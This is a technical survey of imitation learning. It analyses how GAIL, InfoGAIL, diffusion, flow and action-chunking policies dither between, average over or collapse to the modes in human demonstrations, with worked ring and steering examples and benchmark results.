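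ρ(s) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) ρ(s′, a)

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and the sum covers every s′ and a. This holds whatever the agent remembers, because the environment responds only to the present state and action. By the definition of π, ρ(s′, a) equals π(a | s′) ρ(s′), which gives

ρ(s) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) π(a | s′) ρ(s′)

The visit counts of the Markov policy π satisfy the same equation. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, because the total absolute difference between any two solutions is at most γ times itself and so must be zero. The Markov policy therefore visits each state as often as the original behavior did. Multiplying these visit counts by π(a | s) shows that it also takes each action in each state as often.

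Syed, Bowling and Schapire proved the version for mixed policies in 2008, and Zahavy and colleagues rely on it. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved a more general version for infinite state spaces and any memory that resets between runs. They knew of the basic result only from unpublished lecture notes, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites earlier proofs, including one from 1988. Discounting is enough for the theorem to hold. Without it, expected visits can be infinite, and a matching Markov policy may not exist.

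Laroche and colleagues also give a small example of what the conversion loses. It has one state and two actions, "repeat" and "stop", and the original policy repeats n times and then stops. With n = 9 and no discounting, every run lasts exactly ten steps. The matching Markov policy stops with probability 1/10 at each step. Its runs also last ten steps on average, but one in ten ends immediately, and fewer than 4% last exactly ten steps. Laroche and colleagues proved in general that the Markov policy can still produce every run the original policy can, so the problem is the extra runs that the conversion makes possible.

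### Two demonstrators on a ring

Suppose two demonstrators move around a ring of positions, and each contributes half the recorded runs. One always steps clockwise, the other always steps counterclockwise, and both start from a random position. At every position, half the recorded steps go each way. The Markov policy that matches these frequencies therefore steps in either direction with equal probability, so it produces a random walk.

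| | Demonstrators | Matching Markov policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that go clockwise, at every position | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Typical net movement after 100 steps | 100 | about 10 |
| Chance that ten steps contain no reversal | 1 | 1/512 |
| Average steps to reach the far side of a ring of 200 positions | 100 | 10,000 |

The net movement is about 10 because the steps are independent. Each adds 1 to the variance of the net movement, so the standard deviation after 100 steps is √100. The probability of ten steps without a reversal is (1/2)⁹, because the first step can go either way and the other nine must match it. On a ring of N positions, a random walk takes d(N − d) steps on average to reach a point d positions away, which is 100 × 100 here.

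This is pure dithering. At each position, the walk takes a step that half the demonstrators would take there, but the walk as a whole resembles neither demonstrator's path.

Whether dithering matters depends on the task. If the reward is a sum over individual state-action pairs, the walk gets exactly the same reward on average as the demonstrators, because occupancy determines that sum. But if the task is to carry a parcel to the point opposite the start, the reward depends on where the run began, which can't be determined from the current position, and the walk takes 100 times as long as either demonstrator.

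The theorem also depends on what counts as the state. If the state included the direction of the last step, the same formula would give a policy that chooses its first direction by a coin toss and then keeps going that way.

### How much a judge has to see

Suppose a judge receives equal numbers of short extracts from the demonstrators' runs and from the walk, and must say which source each came from. If an extract is a single state-action pair, the judge can only guess, because every pair is equally common in both sources.

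If the judge sees two successive steps, they can attribute every extract with a reversal to the walk and every other extract to the demonstrators. They will be right about all the demonstrators' extracts and half of the walk's, for an accuracy of 75%. With k successive steps, the accuracy is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so ten steps are enough to be right 99.9% of the time.

The judge needs the second action as well as the state that the first one leads to. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) proves that adding only the next state to each state-action pair leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence unchanged, because both agents act in the same environment and the next state therefore depends on the pair in the same way.

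Some methods compare only states, not actions. Burnwal and colleagues note that matching state occupancy does not in general ensure behavior like the demonstrator's. On the ring, even a policy that never moved would match the demonstrator's state occupancy. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) instead trains its classifier on pairs of states from the same trajectory, including pairs far apart in time. That would work on the ring if it has more than two positions, because a walker is often back at the same position two steps later and a demonstrator is not.

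### What GAIL's optimum guarantees

GAIL replaces the judge with a neural network called the discriminator, which sees single state-action pairs. In Ho and Ermon's version, its output D(s, a) lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the pair came from the imitator. Training looks for a solution to

min over π, max over D of E_π[ ln D(s, a) ] + E_E[ ln(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

where E_π averages over the imitator's pairs, E_E averages over the demonstrators', and H is the entropy of the policy's choices. Training alternates between improving D on the current policy's pairs and adjusting the policy by reinforcement learning, with ln D(s, a) as the cost of each step.

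For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), where ρ_π and ρ_E are the two occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective leaves, apart from a constant and the entropy term,

KL(ρ_π || m) + KL(ρ_E || m), with m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it. It is zero only when the occupancy measures are equal. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one Markov policy, so GAIL has a single best policy when λ = 0, data is unlimited and the networks are flexible enough.

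If the demonstrator follows a single Markov policy, the best imitator is that same policy, so its whole trajectories match too. But two demonstrators who each follow a Markov policy can together produce behavior that is not Markov. On the ring, for example, anyone who has seen the last step can predict the next one. GAIL's best policy there is the random walk. A better discriminator or more demonstrations would bring GAIL closer to that walk, and so would the entropy term, because choosing each step by coin toss gives the highest possible entropy.

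Ho and Ermon's experiments covered the favorable case. They trained one demonstrator with reinforcement learning for each of nine simulated control tasks. On the harder simulated bodies, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a 3D humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavior cloning never passed 60%. The score was the total cost over a run, which the occupancy measure determines, so it would not have revealed any dithering.

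One possible remedy is to give the discriminator longer sequences of steps. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) derives a method that discriminates between full trajectories and fits their distribution. However, a policy without memory can't make full use of such a discriminator. On the ring, a discriminator given two successive steps assigns the random walk and a policy that always goes clockwise the same divergence from the demonstrators, 0.43 nats. With three steps, the random walk's divergence rises to 0.76, while the clockwise policy's stays at 0.43. The longer sequences therefore favor the clockwise policy, which follows a plan but never goes counterclockwise, as half the demonstrators did. Reproducing both kinds of demonstration requires a policy that stores which direction it chose.

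### InfoGAIL

Li, Song and Ermon (2017) give the policy such a memory in *InfoGAIL*. They assume each demonstration comes from one of several unknown policies. At the start of each run, the imitator draws a latent code c, a label with no preset meaning, from a fixed distribution. It keeps that c until the run ends and acts according to π(a | s, c). This is a mixed policy like those of apprenticeship learning, except that one network represents all the components.

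Nothing in GAIL's objective makes the network use the code, and a random walk that ignores it would be just as good. Li and colleagues therefore added a reward for mutual information, which measures how much a trajectory τ reveals about the code behind it. They could not compute this quantity directly, so they trained another network, Q, to guess the code, and used the lower bound

L(π, Q) = E[ ln Q(c | τ) ] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ)

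where H(c) is the entropy of the code. Training subtracts λ₁L from GAIL's objective, so a policy benefits when its code is easy to guess. On the ring with two equally likely codes, H(c) is ln 2. A policy that ignores the code leaves Q with an even guess, so L is −ln 2 + ln 2 = 0. If one code always means clockwise and the other always means counterclockwise, Q guesses perfectly and L reaches its maximum, ln 2. The occupancy measure is the same in both cases, so the extra term decides in favor of commitment.

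This does not guarantee that the policy commits to a plan. Suppose the ring has an even number of positions. Under the first code, the policy steps clockwise from even positions and counterclockwise from odd ones, and under the second it does the reverse. Under either code, it moves back and forth between two neighboring positions forever. Averaged over the codes, every state-action pair is still equally common, and a single pair still reveals the code, so the full objective gives this policy the same score as the one that goes around the ring. A neural network is more likely to learn to go around the ring because that rule is simpler, but the objective does not require it.

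Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL with an agent that moves across a plane at constant speed and chooses its direction. The unlabeled demonstrations follow three different circle-like paths. Behavior cloning drifted away from them. GAIL produced circles but did not separate the three kinds, which Li and colleagues describe as learning an average policy. InfoGAIL reproduced each kind under its own code. All three methods used the same architecture with a three-valued code, and only InfoGAIL had the mutual-information term, so the comparison isolates that term's effect. The ring argument can't fully explain GAIL's failure here, because the agent observed its last five positions, which carry some information about the circle it is following.

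The driving tests used a racing simulator, with camera images as the main input. In the *turn* task, the human demonstrators took a bend in either the inside or the outside lane, and in the *pass* task, they overtook a car on the left or the right. Each task had 80 demonstrations of 100 frames and a two-valued code. By the end of training, each code value corresponded to one way of driving, with few exceptions. Q also sorted the demonstrators' state-action pairs into the two kinds without labels. It was correct for nearly all pairs in *turn* and for 81.9% in *pass*, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for a convolutional network classifier.

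GAIL's behavior in *pass* is the closest in these experiments to the ring. The car overtook on the right and then, once it was ahead, swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which receives only state-action pairs and so does not require a whole run to resemble any demonstration. That explanation fits, but the policy's form probably contributed. The policy was a bell curve of fixed width over steering, which can't give high probability to both left and right while avoiding the middle. InfoGAIL's policy had the same form, but the code let it use a different bell curve for each side.

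In the *turn* task, Li and colleagues also gave the trained policy a code halfway between the two it had learned, and the car took a path between the lanes. They regard this as a sign of some ability to generalize. It was harmless on an open bend, but interpolating between two ways around a tree would be dangerous.

In InfoGAIL's best-known driving result, the policy drove an average distance of 1,227 before a collision, compared with 1,204 for the human and 914 for GAIL. Those runs tested the method's other changes, including an added reward for speed, without a latent code, so the result is not evidence about codes.

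### What later work found about latent codes

A code drawn at random can be wrong for the situation. In *Triple-GAIL*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2020) note that drivers look at the traffic to decide whether to change lanes. They trained a selector network to choose the code from the current state and the previous action. The demonstrations were 150 thirteen-second stretches of real highway driving, which they labeled by rule as moving left, staying in lane or moving right, with 50 of each. Cars controlled by Triple-GAIL drove the road without a collision in 80.9% of runs, compared with 73.9% for GAIL and 6.8% for behavior cloning. Their positions were also closer to the demonstrators' for all three maneuvers.

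A version with a selector that was trained separately and then frozen reached only 65.5%, worse than GAIL without any codes, although it separated the maneuvers more clearly. Fei and colleagues suggest that the frozen selector chose poorly. Their second test, a small strategy game, shows how much the wrong mode can lower the win rate. They wrote a separate set of instructions for playing each of two computer opponents. Following the instructions won 95% and 91% of games against the intended opponent, but only 38% and 54% against the other. Triple-GAIL won 74% and 68%, and giving it the correct label raised this to 79% and 76%.

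The selector can also change its choice during a run, so dithering could return. Access to the previous action should help, since on the ring it is enough to keep the policy going the same way. Fei and colleagues report that the selector chose the right maneuver 90.7% of the time, but not how often it switched.

A fixed code, however, can commit the policy to one intention for too long. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) notes that methods like InfoGAIL assume the hidden state stays the same throughout a task, so they are unsuitable when a demonstrator's intention changes partway through. For example, no single direction describes the plan of a demonstrator who goes around the ring once and then turns back. The policy has to keep each intention for as long as the demonstrator does, which is sometimes less than a whole run.

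Kobayashi, Horii and colleagues (2019), in *Situated GAIL*, criticize InfoGAIL for giving the code only to the policy. They want to learn several tasks with different goals, and a discriminator that doesn't know the task can't reward each one differently. Their method gives a task label to both networks, which requires someone to label the demonstrations. With these labels, the discriminator could also detect the policy that moves back and forth on the ring, because the clockwise demonstrator's data contain no counterclockwise steps. Kobayashi and colleagues also describe GAIL as taking the mean of a left and a right route around an obstacle. But GAIL's exact optimum would choose between the routes at random, so a policy would drive into the middle only if it were too limited to represent both.

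Recent work on traffic simulation needs many drivers who differ from one another. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists diversity collapse, in which all the simulated drivers converge on similar behavior, as a key failure of adversarial training with many agents. It reviews Burn-InfoGAIL, which separates driving styles and, as Fei and colleagues describe it, infers the code for a style from an initial stretch of demonstration instead of drawing it at random. It also reviews Symphony, which gives each agent goals that keep its intention distinct over a long drive and uses a discriminator to guide a search over possible continuations.

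Similar problems occur without a discriminator. *LAR-MoE* (2026), a robot-learning method, models demonstrations as a mixture of hidden policies, with a separate network for each part of the behavior. When all the parts train together, frequently chosen networks learn faster and are then chosen even more, leaving others almost unused. The method avoids this by first training the component that chooses among the networks. *MIMIC-D* (2025) trains several agents to coordinate without a central planner, and reports that in highly symmetric settings they can independently pick incompatible modes and then collide or stall. Each agent may be following through on a choice a human would make, but the demonstrators made their choices together.

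### Imitators that avoid finishing

Adversarial imitators have another well-known way of doing what no demonstrator would, and it arises even with a single demonstrator. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced it to the sign of the reward. A common choice is

r(s, a) = −ln(1 − D(s, a))

where D is now the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's labeling. This reward is never negative. In most implementations, an agent that finishes the task receives nothing afterward, so it can earn more by staying close to the demonstrated states and not finishing.

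Their example has two states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both agents' steps, so D is 1/2 and the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. The step to the goal is half of the demonstrator's steps but a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is ln 3, or 1.10. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations and earns about zero. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns

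0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

while the route with the loop earns

0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop yields a higher return than the direct route, and looping forever would yield about 35 under the same rewards. In general, the direct route yields a higher return only if the reward for the first step is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal, or about 2% of it.

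Unlike the random walk on the ring, the looping imitator does not match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, because it takes a step the demonstrator never took. The implementation is at fault because it cuts runs off at the goal. GAIL's theory treats every run as infinite, so every policy has the same total number of discounted steps. Cutting runs off breaks this assumption and makes longer runs more valuable. Even if the imitator matched the demonstrator perfectly, so that D was 1/2 for both demonstrated steps, the loop would earn 2.05 and the direct route 1.38.

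Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the task ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. At a perfect match, that reward is also ln 2 per step, so an agent that finishes early loses no reward. In the example, the agent then earns 69.3 on the direct route and 68.6 on the loop, because the step back is the only one that gives no reward.

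The repair was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. People gave the demonstrations using virtual-reality controllers. The imitator learned quickly with the absorbing state but failed completely without it, even with 600 demonstrations.

The alternative reward ln D is never positive, so it creates the opposite incentive. An agent may end the run early, for example by falling over, to avoid further penalties. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained policy. Learning a reward for the absorbing state addresses these cases too.

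The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 1/2 for every pair, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than behavior cloning. A good score on a task that rewards survival may therefore come as much from the sign of the reward as from imitation.

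Researchers still have to design around this problem. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the same incentive to stay alive in robot manipulation tasks that end on success. It puts an upper bound on the learned reward and subtracts that bound, so that every step is penalized and finishing is always attractive. This suits tasks with a definite end, but as Kostrikov and colleagues warn, an always-negative reward can't represent a task where the aim is to keep going.

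## When does an imitator average two good actions into a bad one?

Unlike dithering, averaging produces actions that no demonstrator took. Behavior cloning averages actions only if the demonstrations contain more than one mode and the policy is too simple to represent the modes separately.

### Steering at the trunk

Let −1 stand for steering left and +1 for steering right, with equal frequency, and suppose that any angle between −0.5 and +0.5 hits the tree. A policy that outputs a single angle m has an expected squared error of

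½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1

Suppose half the drivers steer left around a tree (−1) and half steer right (+1). If an imitator always outputs the steering value m, its mean squared error is m² + 1. This is lowest at m = 0, where the error is 1 and the car drives straight into the trunk. Always steering right, as half the drivers did, has an error of 2. A larger network or more data doesn't help, because steering into the trunk gives the lowest possible error.

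A policy that samples its angle from a normal distribution of fixed width has the same optimum, because the logarithm of a normal density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the mean. If training can also adjust the width, the best fit under forward KL still centers on 0 and widens to a standard deviation of 1. The resulting policy hits the tree on 38% of runs and steers more sharply than 1.5, left or right, on another 13%.

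To compare divergences, suppose the drivers' angles vary around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the imitator must use one bell curve of that width. The imitator can choose only where to center the curve.

| Center of the imitator's curve | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the trunk) | 11.8 nats | 1.3 nats | 9.1 nats |
| +1 (right of the tree) | 24.3 nats | 0.43 nats | 0.69 nats |

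Forward KL is lowest when the imitator steers at the trunk. Reverse KL has two minima, one very close to each side the drivers choose, and its value there is about ln 2 because the imitator ignores half the drivers.

The imitator averages only when the drivers disagree and it is limited to one bell curve. If every driver went left, all three divergences would put the curve at −1. If the imitator could use two bell curves, it could copy the drivers exactly. Even when the imitator does average, this does harm only if the middle action is a bad one. Datres and colleagues point out that a policy that averages modes can still succeed if the in-between action happens to work, as it would if the drivers were choosing between two lanes with an empty lane between them.

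### Does Jensen–Shannon matching average too?

Ke and colleagues claim that GAIL, which minimizes Jensen–Shannon divergence, often interpolates between modes as behavior cloning does. Their simplest test has one state and three actions, a, b and c. The demonstrator picks a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The imitator can use only three policies: A always picks a, B always picks b, and M picks a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. When the divergences were computed exactly, minimizing reverse KL yielded A, while minimizing forward KL or Jensen–Shannon yielded M. On a three-by-three grid, Jensen–Shannon again gave the same result as forward KL. With gradient-based training instead of exact enumeration, the reverse-KL imitator settled on one mode in both environments, while the forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon imitators did not.

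These results depend on how bad M is. If w = 2ε is the probability that M stays with a demonstrated action, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrator, on the scale Ho and Ermon use, is

2 ln 2 + w ln w − (1 + w) ln(1 + w)

The divergence of A is 0.43 nats, and M has the same value at w = ½. Jensen–Shannon is therefore lower for M when M takes the undemonstrated action less than half the time, and lower for A when M takes it more often. Ke and colleagues also varied ε and found that Jensen–Shannon fell between the two KL divergences in this way. In the steering example, minimizing Jensen–Shannon produces a policy that commits to one side.

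So the claim holds for some problems and not for others. Ke and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that Jensen–Shannon can behave either way, depending on the environment, the demonstrations and the starting point of the optimization. GAIL's objective can therefore lead to the sudden swerve after overtaking in Li and colleagues' simulator, but it does not have to.

The larger experiments, on six simulated bodies, don't address the question because Ke and colleagues generated the demonstrations with reinforcement-learning policies that had only one mode. Both algorithms also tended to get stuck, so the researchers gave the true reward a weight of 20% in training. Reverse KL then scored higher than GAIL on three bodies and about the same on the other three.

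### What reverse KL gives up

An imitator that minimizes reverse KL may never learn one of the demonstrated routes. Which route it keeps depends on the mix of demonstrations and how the policy is initialized. If a fallen branch later blocks the left side of the tree, a policy that learned only the left route has no alternative, even though half of its demonstrations went right.

Reverse KL is also harder to compute. Forward KL can be computed from a recording, but reverse KL requires the demonstrator's probability for each of the imitator's actions, which a recording doesn't contain. Ke and colleagues run the policy in the environment and use a discriminator to estimate the ratio between the demonstrator's and the imitator's probabilities. The estimate is only a lower bound, and they warn that it may need exponentially many samples because the ratio can be unbounded. Alternatively, they query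 the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does. Fine-tuning a language model avoids this problem because the base model supplies a probability for any text.

Most robotics work instead keeps training objectives that need only recorded demonstrations and makes the policy flexible enough to represent several modes.

### Policies with room for both sides

A mixture density network outputs several bell curves and a weight for each:

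π(a | s) = Σₖ wₖ(s) N(a; μₖ(s), σₖ(s)²)

Two curves with weights of ½ and centers at −1 and +1 fit the drivers' actions in front of the tree, so minimizing forward KL no longer favors the middle. The designer has to choose the number of curves in advance.

Another approach divides the steering range into bins and predicts a probability for each. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that this makes actions coarser and can lose the link between related action dimensions. Suppose half the drivers brake and go left, while the other half accelerate and go right. A policy that draws steering and speed independently will accelerate to the left or brake to the right on half its runs. Predicting one first and conditioning the other on it prevents this. Robot models built on language models can do the same with a string of action tokens, but decoding takes time. According to *Physical AI*, one faster version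 predicts all the tokens at once and so no longer models their joint distribution explicitly.

Latent-variable policies draw a random code and turn it into an action. During training, an encoder computes the code from the demonstrated action, and a penalty with weight β keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution so that the policy can draw its own codes later. Datres and colleagues proved that the code must carry at least ln K nats of information about the action to reproduce K equally likely modes without error, and that the penalty limits this information to a constant divided by β. If β is too large, the code carries almost no information and the policy averages the modes again. ACT, a widely used policy of this kind, defaults to β = 10, which Datres and colleagues consider likely to leave it with a single mode.

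Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action over several small steps. To train a flow policy, one draws noise z, a demonstrated action a and a time t between 0 and 1, and forms the point

x = t a + (1 − t) z

The network learns to predict the velocity a − z from x, t and the observation, with squared error as the loss. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1.

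Squared error still produces an average here, but a different one at each point. For drivers who steer exactly −1 or +1, the best prediction is

b(x, t) = ( tanh( t x / (1 − t)² ) − x ) / (1 − t)

At t = 0, the hyperbolic tangent is zero and the velocity points toward the trunk, because pure noise is independent of which side the demonstrator took. As t grows, the tangent becomes steeper, and samples slightly right of center move to +1 while those slightly left move to −1. Following the flow exactly takes all positive noise to the right and all negative noise to the left, so each side gets half the runs.

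The policy needs several steps to separate the two actions. With one step, it outputs 0 whatever the noise. With two, it outputs tanh z and hits the tree on 42% of runs. With ten, it hits the tree about once in 10,000 runs. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. With more steps, the sampled paths went around the block instead of running into it.

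A policy that maps random noise to actions must also change steeply near zero, where a tiny difference in noise decides which side it takes. Datres and colleagues proved that a smooth map from noise to actions can't give substantial probability to many well-separated modes. In their navigation experiments, flow policies learned steep maps for tasks with two and four routes and succeeded on 100% and 99% of runs. On two tasks with sixteen routes, the maps were much smoother. About half of the noise between modes produced routes that belonged to neither, and success fell to 47% and 41%, even though the policies covered nearly all the routes. A flexible policy can therefore still average good actions into bad ones if training doesn't make its map steep enough.

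### When a flexible policy picks one side anyway

An imitator can also settle on one of two equally good actions instead of averaging them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started the Push-T task with the block half a turn from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise was equally good. They put every demonstration and its mirror image into the same training batch. Across ten separately trained diffusion policies, each policy still used its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs on average. Eight of them never used the other direction in 50 runs, and the preferred direction varied from policy to policy.

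When the researchers calculated the ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations, sampling with it produced both directions about equally, so the sampling procedure did not cause the collapse. They attribute the collapse to the random pairing of noise with actions in training. Robot actions have few dimensions, so the same noisy input often comes from both a clockwise and a counterclockwise demonstration. The network then learns a response close to the average of the two, and it responded to the difference between the directions only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal denoiser did. With so weak a response, a small accidental bias is enough to send almost every sample in the same direction.

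Their remedy pairs each action with nearby noise from the same batch. On Push-T, this raised the share of runs that took the neglected direction from 2.4% to 35% without lowering the score. On harder tasks, the extra variety reduced success. The rate fell from 87% to 73% on a simulated task with four modes, where the recovered mode worked only 40% of the time, and from 75% to 60% when a real humanoid robot put fruit on a plate.

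Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, found another cause in the data. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a normal dataset contains one action per observation. This makes it unclear whether the demonstrator had two options or always did one thing that changes sharply with small changes in the scene. They built an artificial task with four valid modes and trained on 1,000 observation-action pairs. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the policy memorized that action and used a single mode. With 100 actions for each of 10 observations, it spread its choices evenly over all four. One action per observation was enough once the dataset had 100,000 pairs. Collecting several actions for the same observation requires returning the demonstrator to exactly the same situation, which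 is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a person driving a car.

A collapsed policy avoids averaging because it commits to something a demonstrator would do. It loses the other modes, as a policy trained with reverse KL would, even though it wasn't trained with that objective. Zhang et al. and Chew Chia et al. want to recover those modes mainly to give a robot an alternative when its usual action is blocked, or to give a later search more candidates.

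### Committing to a short run of actions

Most current robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of future actions, called a chunk, and carry out part of it before predicting again. The robot therefore follows one plan until the next prediction. On the ring from the previous section, a policy that chose a direction every ten steps would typically be about 32 positions from its start after 100 steps, compared with 10 for the random walk and 100 for a demonstrator.

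A robot that executes actions in chunks commits to one mode only until the chunk ends. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), long chunks make a robot slow to react, while short ones give it more opportunities to jump between modes. Computing time makes the jumps worse. The paper's robot needed a new action every 20 milliseconds, but its model took 76 milliseconds to produce a chunk, so it had to compute the next chunk while the robot was still moving. In the paper's illustration, the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, so switching between them midway causes a violent jerk.

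An older remedy, temporal ensembling, averages the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. This smooths the motion but brings back the original problem, because the average of a path over an obstacle and a path under it runs into the obstacle. Black and colleagues tested ensembling on 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing and balancing, with demonstrations for each task from six separately trained experts. It did poorly even with no computing delay. On real two-armed robots with an extra delay of 100 milliseconds, it caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robots' safety stop.

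Real-time chunking treats the next chunk of actions like a picture with a missing part. It fixes the actions the robot will carry out while the model is computing, then generates the rest to fit. Where the old and new chunks overlap beyond that point, it pulls the new actions toward the old plan with a strength that fades to zero. Fixing only the first few actions often didn't stop the policy from changing strategy. In six real tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, the robots worked at the same rate with up to 200 milliseconds of added delay. Robots that paused between chunks slowed down steadily as the delay increased. Real-time chunking also gives the policy a short memory, since each new plan depends on the previous one.

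Bidirectional decoding samples many candidate chunks and keeps one that continues the old plan well. It also avoids averaging, but it needed more computation and did worse than real-time chunking in the simulations.

Later methods make the repair during training. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) trains the policy to continue from a fixed set of initial actions. This removes the extra computation at run time and worked better in simulation at long delays, but it loses the gradual pull toward the rest of the old plan. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores that pull by adding a soft region after the fixed actions. *ChunkFlow* (2026) trains directly on the joins between chunks. *ODEAction* (2026) replaces separate chunks with actions that evolve continuously, and reports that the cases with the largest reductions in boundary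 jumps also had the largest gains in success. This doesn't show that the jumps caused the failures, because a generally better policy would improve on both.

Errors occur inside chunks as well as at the joins between them. *When to Switch* (2026) found that errors inside a chunk peak where the robot moves from one subskill to the next, and that these peaks grow with chunk length. A fixed chunk length can be too short to complete one part of a task and too long for another. The paper's method predicts when the robot will switch subskills.

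### How often do robot data contain two modes?

Diffusion and flow policies became popular partly because people expected them to handle several modes. Pan and colleagues tested that explanation on 28 common benchmarks. They compared flow policies with regression policies, which output one action and minimize squared error, and used the same network architectures for both. Earlier comparisons had often given regression a weaker network. With equal networks, flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that needed high precision, such as inserting a part.

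They then looked for modes in three ways. First, they sampled many actions from flow policies in situations chosen to be ambiguous, such as Push-T with the robot on the block's axis of symmetry. The samples formed a single cluster each time.

They also replaced the random samples with fixed choices. In front of the tree, a flow policy that starts from zero noise drives into the trunk, and so does one that averages its samples. On the benchmarks, neither change made much difference:

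| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (several household subtasks) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang (precise assembly) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

For the last test, Pan and colleagues removed any remaining variety from the Tool-Hang data by collecting new demonstrations from a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so every situation had exactly one correct action. Flow still beat regression, by 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 to 0.58 on the human demonstrations. Multiple modes therefore can't explain the whole advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, which is more than the "slight narrowing" the paper describes, and Pan and colleagues accept that the human data may contain some hidden variety. The new demonstrations also came from a neural network, which may be easier for another network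 to copy.

Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to repeated correction combined with noise during training. Their minimal iterative policy predicts an action, shrinks it by a tenth and passes it through the network again, with noise added to the second input during training. The policy isn't trained to learn a distribution, and it would steer at the trunk if the drivers were evenly split. But it matched flow on the benchmarks. On the hardest of four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a robot benchmark, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Noise alone did no better than regression, and repeated correction without noise did worse.

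Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating the number of modes in the data. They grouped similar observations and estimated how many distinct actions followed. Push-T, LIBERO and Meta-World averaged between 1.00 and 1.07 modes, and the highest estimate for any standard benchmark was 1.23, for Kitchen. They also recorded a surgical robot grasping tissue in two ways. This dataset's estimate was 2.27 with chunks of 30 actions, and regression failed on every attempt because it averaged the two grasps. One latent-variable policy collapsed to a single grasp during training and still succeeded 85% of the time.

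These findings are consistent with the tree example. In a small experiment with two actions for the same observation, Pan and colleagues' regression policy also produced an action in the middle, while the flow policy learned both. Pan and colleagues think such cases are rare in the benchmarks because demonstrations are sparse, so the data seldom include two drivers doing different things in nearly the same situation. A regression policy can then learn to go left from one spot and right from another. In Kitchen, where people did the subtasks in different orders, regression reproduced about as many orders as flow did.

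The evidence suggests only that averaging ruins regression where the same observation leads to clearly different actions. The usual benchmarks contain few such observations, so their results are weak evidence about large datasets from many operators, which may contain more. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality multi-task data contains.

### Why flexible policies help with only one mode

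Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a theoretical reason why chunking and diffusion can help even when the demonstrator always does the same thing. A simplified version of their argument has a single number x, which the demonstrator keeps at 0, and the dynamics

xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + uₜ

Here u is the action, ρ is greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The demonstrations never leave 0, so they don't reveal ξ.

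Suppose a small error moves the imitator away from 0. Near 0, any smooth policy that takes no action at 0 behaves like u = kx for some k. Each step then multiplies the error by |k + ρ| if ξ is +1 and by |k − ρ| if ξ is −1. The larger of these factors is at least ρ, so the error grows exponentially for at least one value of ξ. With ρ = 1.1, it is more than 100 times as large after 50 steps.

A policy that picks u = ρx or u = −ρx at random does better. One of the two actions returns x exactly to 0, where it stays, so the chance of still being off course after ten steps is about one in a thousand. If the policy keeps picking the other action, the error grows faster than before, but this becomes less likely with each step. The policy therefore imitates the demonstrator better, even though it has two modes and the demonstrator has one. Averaging its two actions would ruin it, because the average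 is u = 0, which lets the error grow at every step.

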